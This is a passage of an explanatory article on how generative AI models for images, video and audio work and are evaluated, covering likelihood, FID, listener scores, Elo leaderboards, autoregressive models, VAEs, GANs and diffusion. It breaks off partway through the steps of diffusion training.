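# How AI learned to generate images, video and audio, how fast it improved, and why some senior researchers were alarmed

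## What it means to learn to generate

A generative model is a computer program that learns the patterns in a large collection of examples, such as photographs, film clips or recordings, and then produces new items that resemble them. The best-known ones work from a typed description. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion make images, Sora and Veo make video, and Suno makes songs. In the mid-2010s such programs produced small, crude pictures that few people would have mistaken for photographs. Ten years later, people often cannot tell the output from a real recording. This change alarmed some senior AI researchers. They worried about forgery, and also that AI in general might be advancing faster than anyone had planned for, given how quickly image generation had improved. Judging either concern requires some knowledge of what the models do and how the quality of their output is measured.

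### The data distribution

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels and each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. A square image of 1024 × 1024 pixels is therefore a list of 3,145,728 numbers. Five seconds of video at 1280 × 720 pixels and 24 frames a second comes to about 332 million numbers, roughly a hundred times as many. Five seconds of stereo sound takes only 480,000 numbers if the recorder measures the air pressure 48,000 times a second in each of the two channels.

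Any list of the right length is technically an image, but almost none of these lists is a picture of anything. There are 256 to the power 3,145,728 possible lists for the square image, a number with about 7.6 million digits, and one picked at random looks like the static on an untuned television. The numbers in a photograph depend on one another. In a stretch of clear sky, for example, each value might lie within 10 levels of its neighbour's. A random value lands that close at most 21 times in 256, or about 8% of the time, so the chance that a thousand random values in a row do so is about one in 10^1086. Besides smooth areas, a photograph has edges that continue, eyes that match and shadows that fall on the same side, and in a video each frame also has to follow from the last.

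The data distribution, written p(x), is the rule that assigns a probability to every possible list x. It assigns almost no probability to static and more to anything that could pass for a photograph. Nobody can write this rule down, so a model has to learn it from examples, called the training set. The rule depends on that set. If the set contains only faces, even a good picture of a bridge is very improbable. Generating means approximating the rule and then drawing a new item from the approximation, which statisticians call sampling. A good sampler produces each kind of picture about as often as the rule says it should occur, rather than producing the single most probable picture every time.

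Conditioning narrows the range of images a model samples from by having it approximate p(x | prompt) instead of p(x), where the prompt is an extra input the images must fit, usually a line of text. In the lecture *An overview of Generative AI*, Eck (2024), a senior lead at Google DeepMind, pointed out that image quality was already fairly good by 2019 but that users had no easy way to steer the models. Before text prompts let users describe the image they wanted, someone looking for a cute dog in a sushi house could have searched through the possible outputs for hundreds of years.

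Recognition runs the other way. A program that labels photographs approximates p(label | x): three million numbers go in and one word comes out, and the program is free to ignore everything that does not bear on the word. It can tell a dog from a cat by the ears and have no information at all about how fur catches the light. A generator has to settle every one of the three million numbers, and settle them consistently. Bayes' rule makes the gap exact:

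p(x | dog) = p(dog | x) × p(x) / p(dog)

A recogniser supplies the first factor on the right but not the hard part, p(x), which separates photographs from static.

### Neural networks and training

The program that stands in for the unknown distribution is a neural network: a long chain of multiplications and additions, arranged in layers, with a simple non-linear step between one layer and the next. The multipliers, known as weights, number in the millions or billions. They start out random, so at first the output is junk. Training adjusts them. The designer picks a loss, a single number that measures how far the output is from what it should have been. Calculus then gives, for every weight at once, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the training program moves each weight a little that way:

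new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

It does this for one small batch of examples after another, over many thousands of rounds. Anything the finished network has learned about eyes or shadows is there because it lowered the loss, not because someone wrote a rule.

Many of today's large models arrange their layers as a transformer, a design from 2017. The program first cuts its input into tokens, which are units such as a word piece, a square patch of an image or a code for a slice of sound. For each token, the network computes three short lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query, entry by entry, by the key of every token and adds up the products to get a score for each pair. It converts those scores into positive shares that sum to 1, then updates the token with the average of all the values, weighted by these shares. This operation,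 called attention, lets a patch that contains a left eye draw on the patch that contains the right eye, however far apart they are, so the two can come out the same colour. Because every token is scored against every other, doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of scores, which is a serious problem for video.

### Maximum likelihood

A network needs a loss, and the traditional choice for generative models is maximum likelihood: pick the weights under which the training examples come out as probable as possible. The usual yardstick, as *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) gives it, is the average log-likelihood over N examples,

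L = (1/N) × Σ log p_model(xᵢ)

and the loss is simply −L. The logarithm turns a product of many tiny probabilities into a sum.

Suppose a pixel is black in seven of ten training images and white in the other three. A model that gives black a probability of 0.5 gets L = −0.69. A model that gives it 0.9 does worse, at −0.76, because it gives white a probability of only 0.1. The best possible value is −0.61, which the model reaches by giving black its true share, 0.7. The same holds for whole images. Maximising the average log-likelihood minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average over real data of log p(x) − log p_model(x), because only the second term depends on the model.

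Likelihood also measures how well a model can compress images. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) shows that the negative log-likelihood in base 2 is the average number of bits that an ideal coding scheme built on the model would need to store an image without loss. A model with no information about photographs needs 8 bits for every number, or 25 million bits for the 1024-pixel square, while one that has learned that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar needs far fewer.

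Maximum likelihood pushes a model to spread some probability over everything that might turn up, because the logarithm approaches minus infinity when a real example gets a probability near zero. Theis and colleagues showed the effect by fitting a single bell curve to data that lay in several clumps. Maximum likelihood stretched the curve over all the clumps and the empty space between them, and so gave a lot of probability to things that never occur. When they used two other measures of distance, one of them related to the way adversarial networks train, the curve settled on one clump and missed the others. If a model is too simple for its data, the choice of loss therefore partly determines whether it generates unrealistic samples or leaves out some kinds of real ones.

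Two further difficulties pushed the field away from likelihood. For many kinds of network, nobody can compute p_model(x), because the probabilities of all the possible lists have to sum to 1 and there is no way to add them up. Researchers tried to estimate it from samples instead, but the results were poor. Theis and colleagues report that, on images of handwritten digits, the standard estimate gave a simple clustering method a score of 313 and samples from the true distribution a score of 243, although higher is supposed to be better.

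The second difficulty is that a model's likelihood can be almost unrelated to how good its output looks. Replacing 99 of every 100 of an excellent model's outputs with static lowers its log-likelihood by at most the logarithm of 100, about 4.61, while two ordinary models of tiny 32 × 32 images can differ by thousands. By this measure, the ruined model is nearly as good as the original. Conversely, a program that stores its training photographs and reproduces them with imperceptible changes makes flawless pictures but has a terrible likelihood on photographs it has not stored. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) describes how researchers then turned away from estimated likelihood, judged models only by sample quality, and drifted from learning the distribution to producing pleasing images, a change that went largely unnoticed.

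### Fréchet Inception Distance

Judging samples by eye is slow, and comparing them with real images pixel by pixel hardly works. Theis and colleagues shifted a small image by two pixels, which a viewer barely notices, and its closest match became a different picture. The measure that became standard, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), therefore compares features instead of pixels. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced it in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017).

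The recipe starts with Inception-v3, a recognition network that learned to sort photographs into the thousand categories of ImageNet, a standard collection. Feed it an image and read off the 2,048 numbers in its last pooling layer, just before it settles on a category. Do this for the real images and for 50,000 generated ones. For each set compute the mean m of every feature and the covariance C, which records how much each feature varies and how pairs of features vary together. Then treat both sets as bell curves in 2,048 dimensions and work out the distance between them:

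d² = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. With only one feature, the formula shrinks to (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)², where s is the standard deviation. If the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated ones have mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the formula gives 1 + 1 = 2. This is strictly the squared distance, but papers report it as FID. A lower FID is better. The first term grows when the generated images have too much or too little of some feature on average, and the second grows when they are too varied or too alike. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) traces the idea to a 1957 paper in which the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet asked how to define a distance between two probability distributions.

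Heusel and colleagues tested the measure by spoiling photographs of faces with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls. FID rose steadily with the damage, which is fair evidence that it tracks gross faults. It is much weaker for fine comparisons, mainly because every image passes through one feature extractor. A network trained for recognition learns to ignore texture and sharpness, as *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out, but people notice both. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) mapped which parts of an image most influenced the distance and found that, in pictures of faces, it was typically not the face.

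A mean and a covariance also leave out much of the information in a set of images. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started with random pixels and adjusted them only to match the Inception mean and covariance of real photographs. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for fresh real photographs. Both sets held only 512 images, far fewer than the usual 50,000, and small sets inflate FID. In another of Chen's tests, comparing real features with other real features gave an FID of 24.3 with 2,000 images in each set and 1.99 with 25,000. Two FIDs are therefore comparable only at the same sample size. They also need the same reference photographs, because *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) shows that FID depends on how the reference set is built.

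By 2026 FID had largely stopped being useful for judging the best image generators. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) calculated that real ImageNet photographs held back from training score 1.68 against the training set. They then trained generators to lower the distance directly and got below 0.8, a better score than the real photographs, even though people who compared the best of these generators with real photographs still preferred the photographs more often. Yang and colleagues suggest averaging the distance over six feature extractors. *FeaTok* (2026), a later paper on image generation, already does this, and cautions against treating a small fall in FID as a clear gain in quality.

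### Mean opinion scores

A panel of listeners usually judges synthetic speech. Each listener rates clips from 1 to 5, and the average is called the mean opinion score, or MOS. Speech researchers borrowed the method from telephone engineering, where *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), a standard from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, is still in force. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026), a test plan for synthetic speech in Pashto, describes a careful version. Sixteen native speakers rate how natural each clip sounds, regardless of mispronunciations, as bad, poor, fair, good or excellent. File names don't reveal the source, the order is random, and some clips are repeated to check whether each listener rates them consistently.

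If ten listeners give 4, 4, 5, 3, 4, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 4, the score is 4.0. Five 5s and five 3s also average 4.0, so the score doesn't show how much listeners disagree. It also depends on who is on the panel. In the data behind *MOS-Bias* (2026), men gave consistently higher ratings than women, whoever was speaking. Ratings also depend on what else is in the test. A mediocre voice scores higher when the other voices are worse, which *MUSHRA-1S* (2025) calls range-equalizing bias. For such reasons, *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) advises against comparing scores from separate listening tests. A claim that speech synthesis improved from 3.8 to 4.5 over a few years means little unless the same listeners heard both systems.

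As synthetic voices improve, their scores also crowd together near the top of the scale, and *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating text-to-speech, warns that differences among the best systems then disappear from the scores. One remedy is to play listeners two clips and have them rate the first against the second, from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). *TTSDS2* (2025) uses this comparison score alongside the ordinary one.

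### Elo ratings from blind votes

For images and video, paired comparison has become the main public yardstick. A website shows a visitor two outputs for the same prompt without naming the models, and the visitor picks one. A program then finds the set of ratings that makes all the recorded votes as probable as possible, which is maximum likelihood again, on a much smaller problem. The ratings follow the scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. *GenArena* (2026), which applies it to visual generation, gives the probability that model i beats model j as

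P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

Equal ratings mean 50%. A lead of 100 points means 64%, and a lead of 400 means ten wins for every loss.

In a copy of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* from 16 June 2026, Seedance 2.0, from the Chinese company ByteDance, ranked first with a score of 1,211, and Google's Veo 3.1 ranked fourth with 1,094. The 117-point gap implies that Seedance would win about 66% of the votes between the two. That is a clear lead, but the ranks alone don't show that Veo would still win about one vote in three.

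Only the differences between Elo scores are meaningful. Adding 500 points to every model on a leaderboard would leave each prediction unchanged, as *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) makes explicit, so whoever runs the leaderboard has to choose a reference point. *Bernini* (2026), a paper on video generation, gives the average method in its comparison a score of 1,000. Under that convention, a strong new model lowers the rating of every older one, even though the older models' videos are unchanged. The same model can also have different ratings on different leaderboards. On Artificial Analysis's leaderboard for video without sound, HappyHorse-1.0, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 1,357 points and led Seedance 2.0 by 84. On the leaderboard for video with sound, it had 1,211 points and the two were level. A rise in the top Elo score from one year to the next therefore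 doesn't measure how much the videos improved, unless the old and new models were compared on the same leaderboard.

A vote records only a preference. The best evidence comes from chatbots, where voters favour longer and more heavily formatted answers. *RSI Arena* (2026), a voting site for text models, therefore corrects its main rating for style. Something similar presumably happens with pictures. A visitor can choose the better-looking of two clips of a breaking glass without checking whether glass breaks that way.

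### Detection tests

A detection test measures whether people can tell generated items from real ones, which is the question that matters most for forgery. A participant looks at one item at a time and judges whether it is real or generated. In 2023, Stein and colleagues ran a test with more than 1,000 paid participants, 207,000 judgments and 41 models. Each trial showed either a photograph from the training set or an image from one of the models. A model's score was its human error rate, the share of images that participants put in the wrong class. The results also showed that FID did not reliably match human judgment. The images that people found hardest to tell from photographs mostly came from diffusion models, but FID often ranked adversarial networks higher.

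When half the items are real, guessing gives 50% correct, so a result near 50% means that participants could not tell the difference. If nine items in ten are generated, a participant who calls everything fake is right 90% of the time. Even with an equal mix, a participant who calls everything real scores 50% and misses every fake, so a careful study reports separately how often participants mistook fakes for real items and real items for fakes. With 100 independent judgments, guessing will usually score between about 40% and 60%, so an accuracy of 55% could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 judgments, the range narrows to about 49% to 51%.

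The instructions can also affect the result. Stein and colleagues criticised a rival study because its observers had no practice round, were unfamiliar with the training images, and had to decide whether a picture was "photo-realistic", which is a vaguer question than whether it was real. The choice of outputs matters too, since a test that uses each model's best outputs will produce more errors than one that uses random outputs. A high error rate is also evidence only of realism. A model that had memorised a single photograph and returned it every time would fool everybody, at least until they noticed the repetition. The test also differs from ordinary viewing, because people outside the laboratory are not warned that half of what they are about to see is fake.

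## Three early methods: autoregressive models, variational autoencoders and adversarial networks

Between 2013 and 2016, researchers developed three kinds of generative model that avoid the sum over all possible images that makes likelihood hard to compute. An autoregressive model handles an image one value at a time, so only 256 probabilities have to sum to 1 at each step. A variational autoencoder replaces the log-likelihood with a lower bound that a computer can estimate. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator without likelihood, using a second network that is trained to distinguish the generator's output from real images.

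### Autoregressive models

The chain rule of probability turns the probability of a long list into a product of simpler ones:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If the first pixel of an image is black with probability 0.7, and the second is black with probability 0.9 whenever the first one is, then both are black with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Multiplying probabilities in this way gives the exact probability of a whole image under any distribution, so a network that predicts each value well enough from the earlier ones can represent any distribution over images.

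Van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016), in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied the rule to small colour photographs. Their networks go through an image row by row from the top left, and within each pixel they predict red first, then green given red, then blue given both. From all the values so far, the network computes 256 probabilities, one for each level the next value could take. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave the true level. To generate an image, a program samples a level from these probabilities, writes it into the image and runs the network again for the next value.

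The design treats the 256 levels as separate categories and contains no information that level 51 is next to level 52. It still beat a smooth curve over the levels, at 3.06 bits per colour value against 3.22 on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs. Separate probabilities can have several peaks, which helps when a pixel could belong to either a dark roof or a bright sky. The network can make both likely, and the draw then picks one.

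The paper describes two main designs. PixelRNN uses recurrent layers, which carry a running summary of the earlier pixels. PixelCNN uses convolutions, which compute each position's features from a small neighbourhood, using the same weights everywhere. An ordinary convolution would also take in the pixels below and to the right, and even the value being predicted, so PixelCNN masks those inputs by setting their weights to zero. During training all the true values are available, so a masked network can predict every position of an image at once. *Spatial PixelCNN* (2017) lists other papers led by Van den Oord and Kalchbrenner that used masked convolutions for text, audio and video.

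On CIFAR-10, the best PixelRNN needed 3.00 bits to encode each colour value and PixelCNN needed 3.14, compared with 8 for a model that has learned nothing. The samples had convincing local texture but weaker composition, especially at 64 × 64 pixels. Van den Oord and colleagues got more coherent pictures by generating a small image first and then a larger one conditioned on it.

Generation is slow because the network must predict each value before it can predict the next. A 32 × 32 image takes 3,072 predictions, and a 1024 × 1024 image takes 3,145,728, which would take 52 minutes at a thousand predictions a second. WaveNet, which applied the same idea to sound, needed two minutes of computing for each second of audio, according to *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017), a survey of generative models by the lead inventor of GANs.

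Errors can also spread, because the network predicts from real pixels in training but from its own earlier draws in generation, and it never goes back to correct them. Suppose one draw in a thousand gives a value that no photograph would have at that spot. A 32 × 32 image then has a 95% chance of containing at least one such value. The network then has to continue an image unlike those it trained on, which makes further bad draws more likely. This follows from the procedure, but Van den Oord and colleagues did not measure how much it mattered.

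### Variational autoencoders

In *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), Kingma and Welling assumed that every image is generated in two steps. The first step randomly draws a short list of numbers, called the latent z, each from a standard bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then a network called the decoder turns z into a probability distribution over images, p(x | z). The probability of a photograph is the average of p(x | z) over all possible z, which nobody can compute exactly. Estimating this average from random draws hardly works either, because almost every z gives any particular photograph an extremely low probability.

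The solution was to train a second network, the encoder, to find the values of z that could plausibly have produced the photograph. The encoder takes in the photograph and gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent number. The program then draws ε from the standard bell curve and computes z = μ + σ × ε. For example, if μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = −0.4, then z = 0.8. The decoder tries to rebuild the photograph from z. Training requires derivatives, which cannot be calculated through a random choice. Writing z as a sum puts all the randomness in ε, which does not depend on the weights, so the training program can adjust both networks together.

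The quantity it tries to raise is the evidence lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z | x) is the encoder's bell curve, p(z) is the standard one, E is an average over draws of z, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term on the right measures reconstruction by how probable the decoder makes the original photograph. The second is a penalty for moving the encoder's curve away from the standard one. For a single latent number, the penalty equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), which is 0.82 in the example. It is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, but then the latent number contains no information about the photograph. Training therefore keeps a detail in the latent only if it improves reconstruction by more than it raises the penalty.

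Without a penalty for departing from the standard normal distribution, a variational autoencoder's encoder could give every photograph its own isolated spot, and a random code z would usually land between spots, where the decoder has not been trained. The penalty pulls the spots towards that distribution and makes them overlap. To generate an image, a program can then drop the encoder, draw z from the distribution and run the decoder once.

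The bound equals the true log-likelihood only if the encoder's curve matches the exact distribution of z given the photograph. Goodfellow points out that if the curve is too simple, the model can learn a distribution that differs from the data's, even with perfect training and unlimited data.

Variational autoencoders (VAEs) became known for blurred pictures. The usual explanation starts with the decoder, which in Kingma and Welling's version for continuous data puts a bell curve on every pixel. If the width of the curve is fixed, making a photograph more probable is the same as reducing the squared error. Suppose the latent doesn't determine exactly where the edge of a roof falls, so that one pixel is 0 in half the matching photographs and 255 in the other half. The squared error is lowest at 127.5, a grey that the pixel has in none of them. The same averaging along every edge and strand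 of hair blurs the picture. Goodfellow shows a similar effect in a network trained on squared error to predict the next frame of a video of a turning head. The eyes came out blurry and the ears practically vanished.

Some researchers, including Goodfellow, had instead blamed the blur on maximum likelihood, because it spreads probability over everything that might occur. He came to doubt this when GANs trained to maximise likelihood still made sharp images, and he left the cause open. PixelCNN also trains by maximum likelihood, yet its samples are fairly crisp, which suggests that the bell curve on each pixel causes more of the blur than the loss does.

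### Generative adversarial networks

A GAN also turns random numbers into an image in one pass, but nothing in its training asks it to reconstruct a photograph. In *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues paired a generator G, which takes random numbers z and outputs an image, with a discriminator D, which takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training set. The two networks train on one quantity in opposite directions:

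min over G, max over D of V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is taken over real images and the second over generated ones. V is high when D outputs nearly 1 for real images and nearly 0 for generated ones. In each round, the training program takes a batch of each and changes the discriminator's weights a little to raise V. It then draws new random numbers and changes the generator's weights a little to lower V.

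For any one image, the contribution to V is p_data log D + p_g log(1 − D), where p_g is the probability that the generator produces it. Setting the slope to zero gives the best possible discriminator:

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

Suppose all cat pictures are identical, all dog pictures are identical, and cats make up 0.6 of the real images but only 0.2 of the generated ones. The best discriminator gives a cat picture a score of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Dogs make up the remaining 0.4 and 0.8, so a dog picture scores 0.33, and the generator can raise its scores by making more cats. Once the proportions match, every picture scores 0.5 and V falls from −1.21 to its minimum of −log 4, about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, against the best discriminator, V reaches this minimum only when the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly. The discriminator estimates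 how a picture's probability in the real data compares with its probability in the generated data, without anyone calculating either one.

The generator never receives a photograph. It learns from a gradient passed back through the discriminator. Because the discriminator is also a network, calculus gives the direction in which each pixel of a generated image should change to raise D. Backpropagation through the generator then converts these pixel changes into changes to its weights. GAN images are presumably sharp in part because a discriminator can easily detect the grey average that minimises squared error, though Goodfellow wrote in his tutorial that the reason was not entirely clear.

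Early in training, the generator's gradient nearly disappears. Its output is so poor that the discriminator might give it a probability D of only 0.01 of being real. The slope of log(1 − D), measured against the discriminator's raw score before it is converted to a probability, has size D, or 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to raise log D instead, which has slope 1 − D, or 0.99. This makes the generator's signal 99 times stronger without changing the equilibrium. The generator also learns through small adjustments to its output, which are possible with pixels but not with words, so GANs were a poor fit for text.

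### Unstable training and mode collapse

The proof about the best generator assumes that training can adjust the probability of each image directly. Real training adjusts weights, and an update that improves one network can undo the progress of the other. Goodfellow's tutorial illustrates this with the game V = xy, in which one player changes x to lower V and the other changes y to raise it. The equilibrium is at x = 0, y = 0. With simultaneous steps of size 0.1, the updates are

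x → x − 0.1y,  y → y + 0.1x

Each round multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1.01. A game that starts at x = 1, y = 0 spirals outward and, after 100 rounds, is 64% further from the equilibrium than at the start. With infinitely small steps, it would stay on the same circle. Real GANs often oscillate similarly, moving from one kind of image to another without settling.

Mode collapse is the most common harmful form of this. A mode is a cluster in the data distribution, such as pictures of one breed of dog, and a collapsed generator turns many different random inputs into almost the same output. If the discriminator stayed fixed, the generator would do best by producing only the image with the highest score. In training, the discriminator learns to reject that image, and the generator moves to another. In a toy experiment that Goodfellow reproduces, the data lay in several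 clusters, and the generator went from one to the next without ever covering them all at once. Complete collapse was rare in practice, but generators often produced many images with the same colours, or several views of the same dog. A discriminator that scores one image at a time cannot directly detect this repetition, so one early remedy was to let it compare each image with the rest of the batch.

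Goodfellow blamed mode collapse on the training procedure. He rejected a popular theory that blamed the measure of distance GANs minimise, because GANs that used maximum likelihood collapsed too. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) more specifically attributes the problem to the standard loss, which only requires the discriminator to separate real images from generated ones. The discriminator can often do this with a single boundary, so the generator can push all its images just past the same stretch of it. The paper's alternative loss scores each generated image relative to a real one, which in effect puts a boundary near every real image. The paper also adds a penalty for steep slopes in the discriminator around both real and generated images.

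They tested this on images of three handwritten digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations. When the penalty covered only real images, training broke down with either loss. When it covered both real and generated images, training with the standard loss was stable but produced only 693 of the combinations, while the paired loss produced all 1,000. This is good evidence that collapse is not inherent in training two networks against each other, though handwritten digits are an easy case. The mathematical guarantee also applies only when training is already close to equilibrium. On photographs of faces, Huang and colleagues report an FID of 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, an earlier GAN of similar size. The comparison is fair because FID tends to favour GANs, and both models are GANs.

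### How the three methods compare

In *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021), Xiao, Kreis and Vahdat describe a "generative learning trilemma", in which existing models could not combine good samples, full coverage of the data and fast generation. In their original forms, the three early methods compare as follows.

| Method | Sharpness | Coverage of the data | Generation | Training |
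|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | Crisp detail, weaker composition | Good | One prediction after another for every value | Stable |
| VAE | Often blurred | Good | One pass | Fairly stable |
| GAN | Sharp | Often poor | One pass | Unstable |

The difference in coverage comes largely from how the models are trained. Training heavily penalizes an autoregressive model for every real image to which it gives almost no probability, and it penalizes a VAE in a similar way through its bound. It doesn't directly penalize a GAN's generator for leaving something out. As late as 2024, *Latent Denoising Diffusion GAN* reported that the GANs in its comparison had a recall below 0.5, where recall is roughly the share of real images that resemble something the model can produce. But viewers notice blur easily and can't see missing variety in a single picture. That probably helped GANs to dominate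 image generation in the late 2010s, when they became known above all for realistic faces.

### What survives in current systems

Recent video and audio generators have mostly converged on diffusion and flow matching, according to *Joint and Cross-Modal Video-Audio Generation and Editing* (Sharma, Navuluru and colleagues, 2026). Many of these systems still contain a VAE, but now use it as a compressor while another model generates the latents.

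Any model that generates tokens in sequence still uses the chain rule, and this includes language models that produce text or images. Tokens make the method much more practical for images. If a compressor represents a 1024 × 1024 image as a 32 × 32 grid of tokens, an autoregressive model makes 1,024 predictions instead of more than three million. The model still can't revise an earlier token.

Discriminators are now mostly used as parts of other systems. Xiao and colleagues used adversarial training to let a diffusion model take a few large steps instead of many small ones, and generated CIFAR-10 images about 2,000 times faster than an earlier diffusion method. Sharma and colleagues list discriminators among the ways to make a video's sound match its picture. Complete GANs are still used where examples are scarce. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small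 Datasets* (2025), for instance, uses Huang and colleagues' design to generate time-lapse images of embryos.

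## Diffusion and flow matching: generating by removing noise

To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to photographs, and a network learns to predict that noise by minimizing squared error. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and runs the network many times, removing a little of the noise each time. Training with squared error blurs the output of many variational autoencoders, and a diffusion network's early guesses at the picture are also blurred averages. The final image is sharp because the program uses those guesses only to choose the direction of a small step.

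### Adding noise

In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015), Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues borrowed an idea from statistical physics. They wanted a model flexible enough for photographs but that did not need a sum over all possible images. Their method destroys the structure in the data in many small steps and trains a model to reverse each one. Learning to undo a small change is easier than describing the whole distribution at once.

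The steps have to be small. Suppose each data point is a single number, either −1 or +1. If one step turned the data into pure noise, reversing it would mean choosing between −1 and +1, and no single bell curve covers just those two values. If a step adds only a little noise, the previous value must be close to the current one, and a bell curve describes the possibilities well. The network then only has to predict that curve's mean and width, which is ordinary regression.

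Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, small photographs, and pictures of bark and dead leaves. Ho, Jain and Abbeel knew of no one who had generated high-quality images this way before their 2020 paper, *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Most later work builds on their model, known as DDPM.

Adding noise requires no learning. At step t, the noisy image is

x_t = √a × x₀ + √(1 − a) × ε

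Here x₀ is the clean image, and ε is a list of independent draws from the standard bell curve, one for each colour value. As t rises, a falls from 1 (no noise) to 0 (only noise). The squares of the two multipliers add up to 1, so if the data have a variance of 1, every noisy version does too. Adding bell-curve noise twice has the same effect as adding a larger amount once, so the program can jump to any noise level without simulating the earlier ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, the first replacing 0.01% of the variance with noise and the last 2%. By the end, a is about 0.00004 and √a is about 0.006, so the image is at 0.6% of its original strength.

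### The best guess under noise

If the data are only −1 or +1, and equally likely, the best possible denoiser has an exact formula. Suppose a noisy value is 0.5 and a is 0.5. It could have come from +1 with a little negative noise or from −1 with a lot of positive noise. The noisy versions of +1 form a bell curve centred on √a, those of −1 form one centred on −√a, and both have variance 1 − a. At 0.5 the curve for +1 is 4.1 times as high as the other, so the clean value is +1 with probability 0.804 and −1 with probability 0.196. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 0.804 − 0.196 = 0.61. For any noise level, the same calculation gives

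best guess of x₀ = tanh(√a × x_t / (1 − a))

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1. The same noisy value of 0.5 leads to very different guesses at different noise levels:

| a | Chance that the clean value is +1 | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 52.5% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 80.4% | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 99.99% | 0.9998 |

Under heavy noise, the best guess is close to 0, the average of the data, although no item in the data has that value. As the noise falls, the guess moves toward one of the real values. With photographs, the best guess from nearly pure noise is a blurred average of the whole training set. It sharpens as the noise falls because fewer pictures remain possible.

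### The score

A second line of research started from a different question and arrived at the same training task. In *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, Song and Ermon (2019) set out to learn the score, the gradient of log p(x). For an image, the score is a list with one number per colour value, giving the direction of change that raises the image's log probability fastest. Multiplying p(x) by a constant only adds a constant to its logarithm, so the gradient stays the same and the sum over all possible images is unnecessary. This is one reason the score is often easier to learn than the probability, according to *Improved Techniques for Training Score-Based Generative Models* (2020).

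Given the score, a program can generate samples by a method called Langevin dynamics. It starts anywhere and repeats

x ← x + (s/2) × score(x) + √s × z

where s is a small step size and z is fresh noise. The score moves x towards more probable images, and the noise stops every run from ending at the nearest peak.

This fails in several ways when applied directly to photographs. Photographs occupy only a thin slice of the space of possible lists, and the gradient is undefined there. When Song and Ermon trained a network on the original CIFAR-10 images, the loss fluctuated irregularly, but it converged once they added noise too faint to see. There are also no training examples far from any photograph, so the network's estimates are poor where sampling begins. Finally, the score near one cluster of images doesn't depend on how common that cluster is. When Song and Ermon tested Langevin dynamics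 on two clusters of points that held one fifth and four fifths of the probability, it got the proportions wrong even with exact scores.

They solved all of these problems by training one network on many noise levels and then sampling at each level in turn, from the noisiest to the least noisy. Heavy noise spreads the clusters until they overlap, so their proportions affect the score. In the two-value example, if +1 made up 90% of the data, the best guess under the heaviest noise would be 0.8 instead of 0.

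The best guess of the clean image also gives the score of the noisy images:

score(x_t) = (√a × best guess − x_t) / (1 − a)

If the clean value x₀ were known, the noisy values would follow a single bell curve centred on √a × x₀, and the gradient of its logarithm would be (√a × x₀ − x_t) / (1 − a). When x₀ is unknown, the gradient is the average of this expression over the possible clean values, weighted by their probabilities given x_t, which is the same as replacing x₀ with the best guess. A network that has learned to remove noise has therefore also learned the score. At x_t = 0.5, the score for a = 0.01 is −0.50, which points towards 0, where nearly pure noise is most concentrated. For a = 0.9 it is +4.49, which points towards 0.95, the centre of the noisy versions of +1.

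### Training and sampling

DDPM brought the two lines of research together. Its network takes in a noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise, using the same weights at every noise level. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Pick a training image x₀, a random step t and fresh noise ε.
2. Compute x_t = √a × x₀ + √(1 − a) × ε.
3. Run the network on x_t and t to get its prediction ε̂.
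4. Change the weights slightly to lower the squared error ‖ε − ε̂‖².

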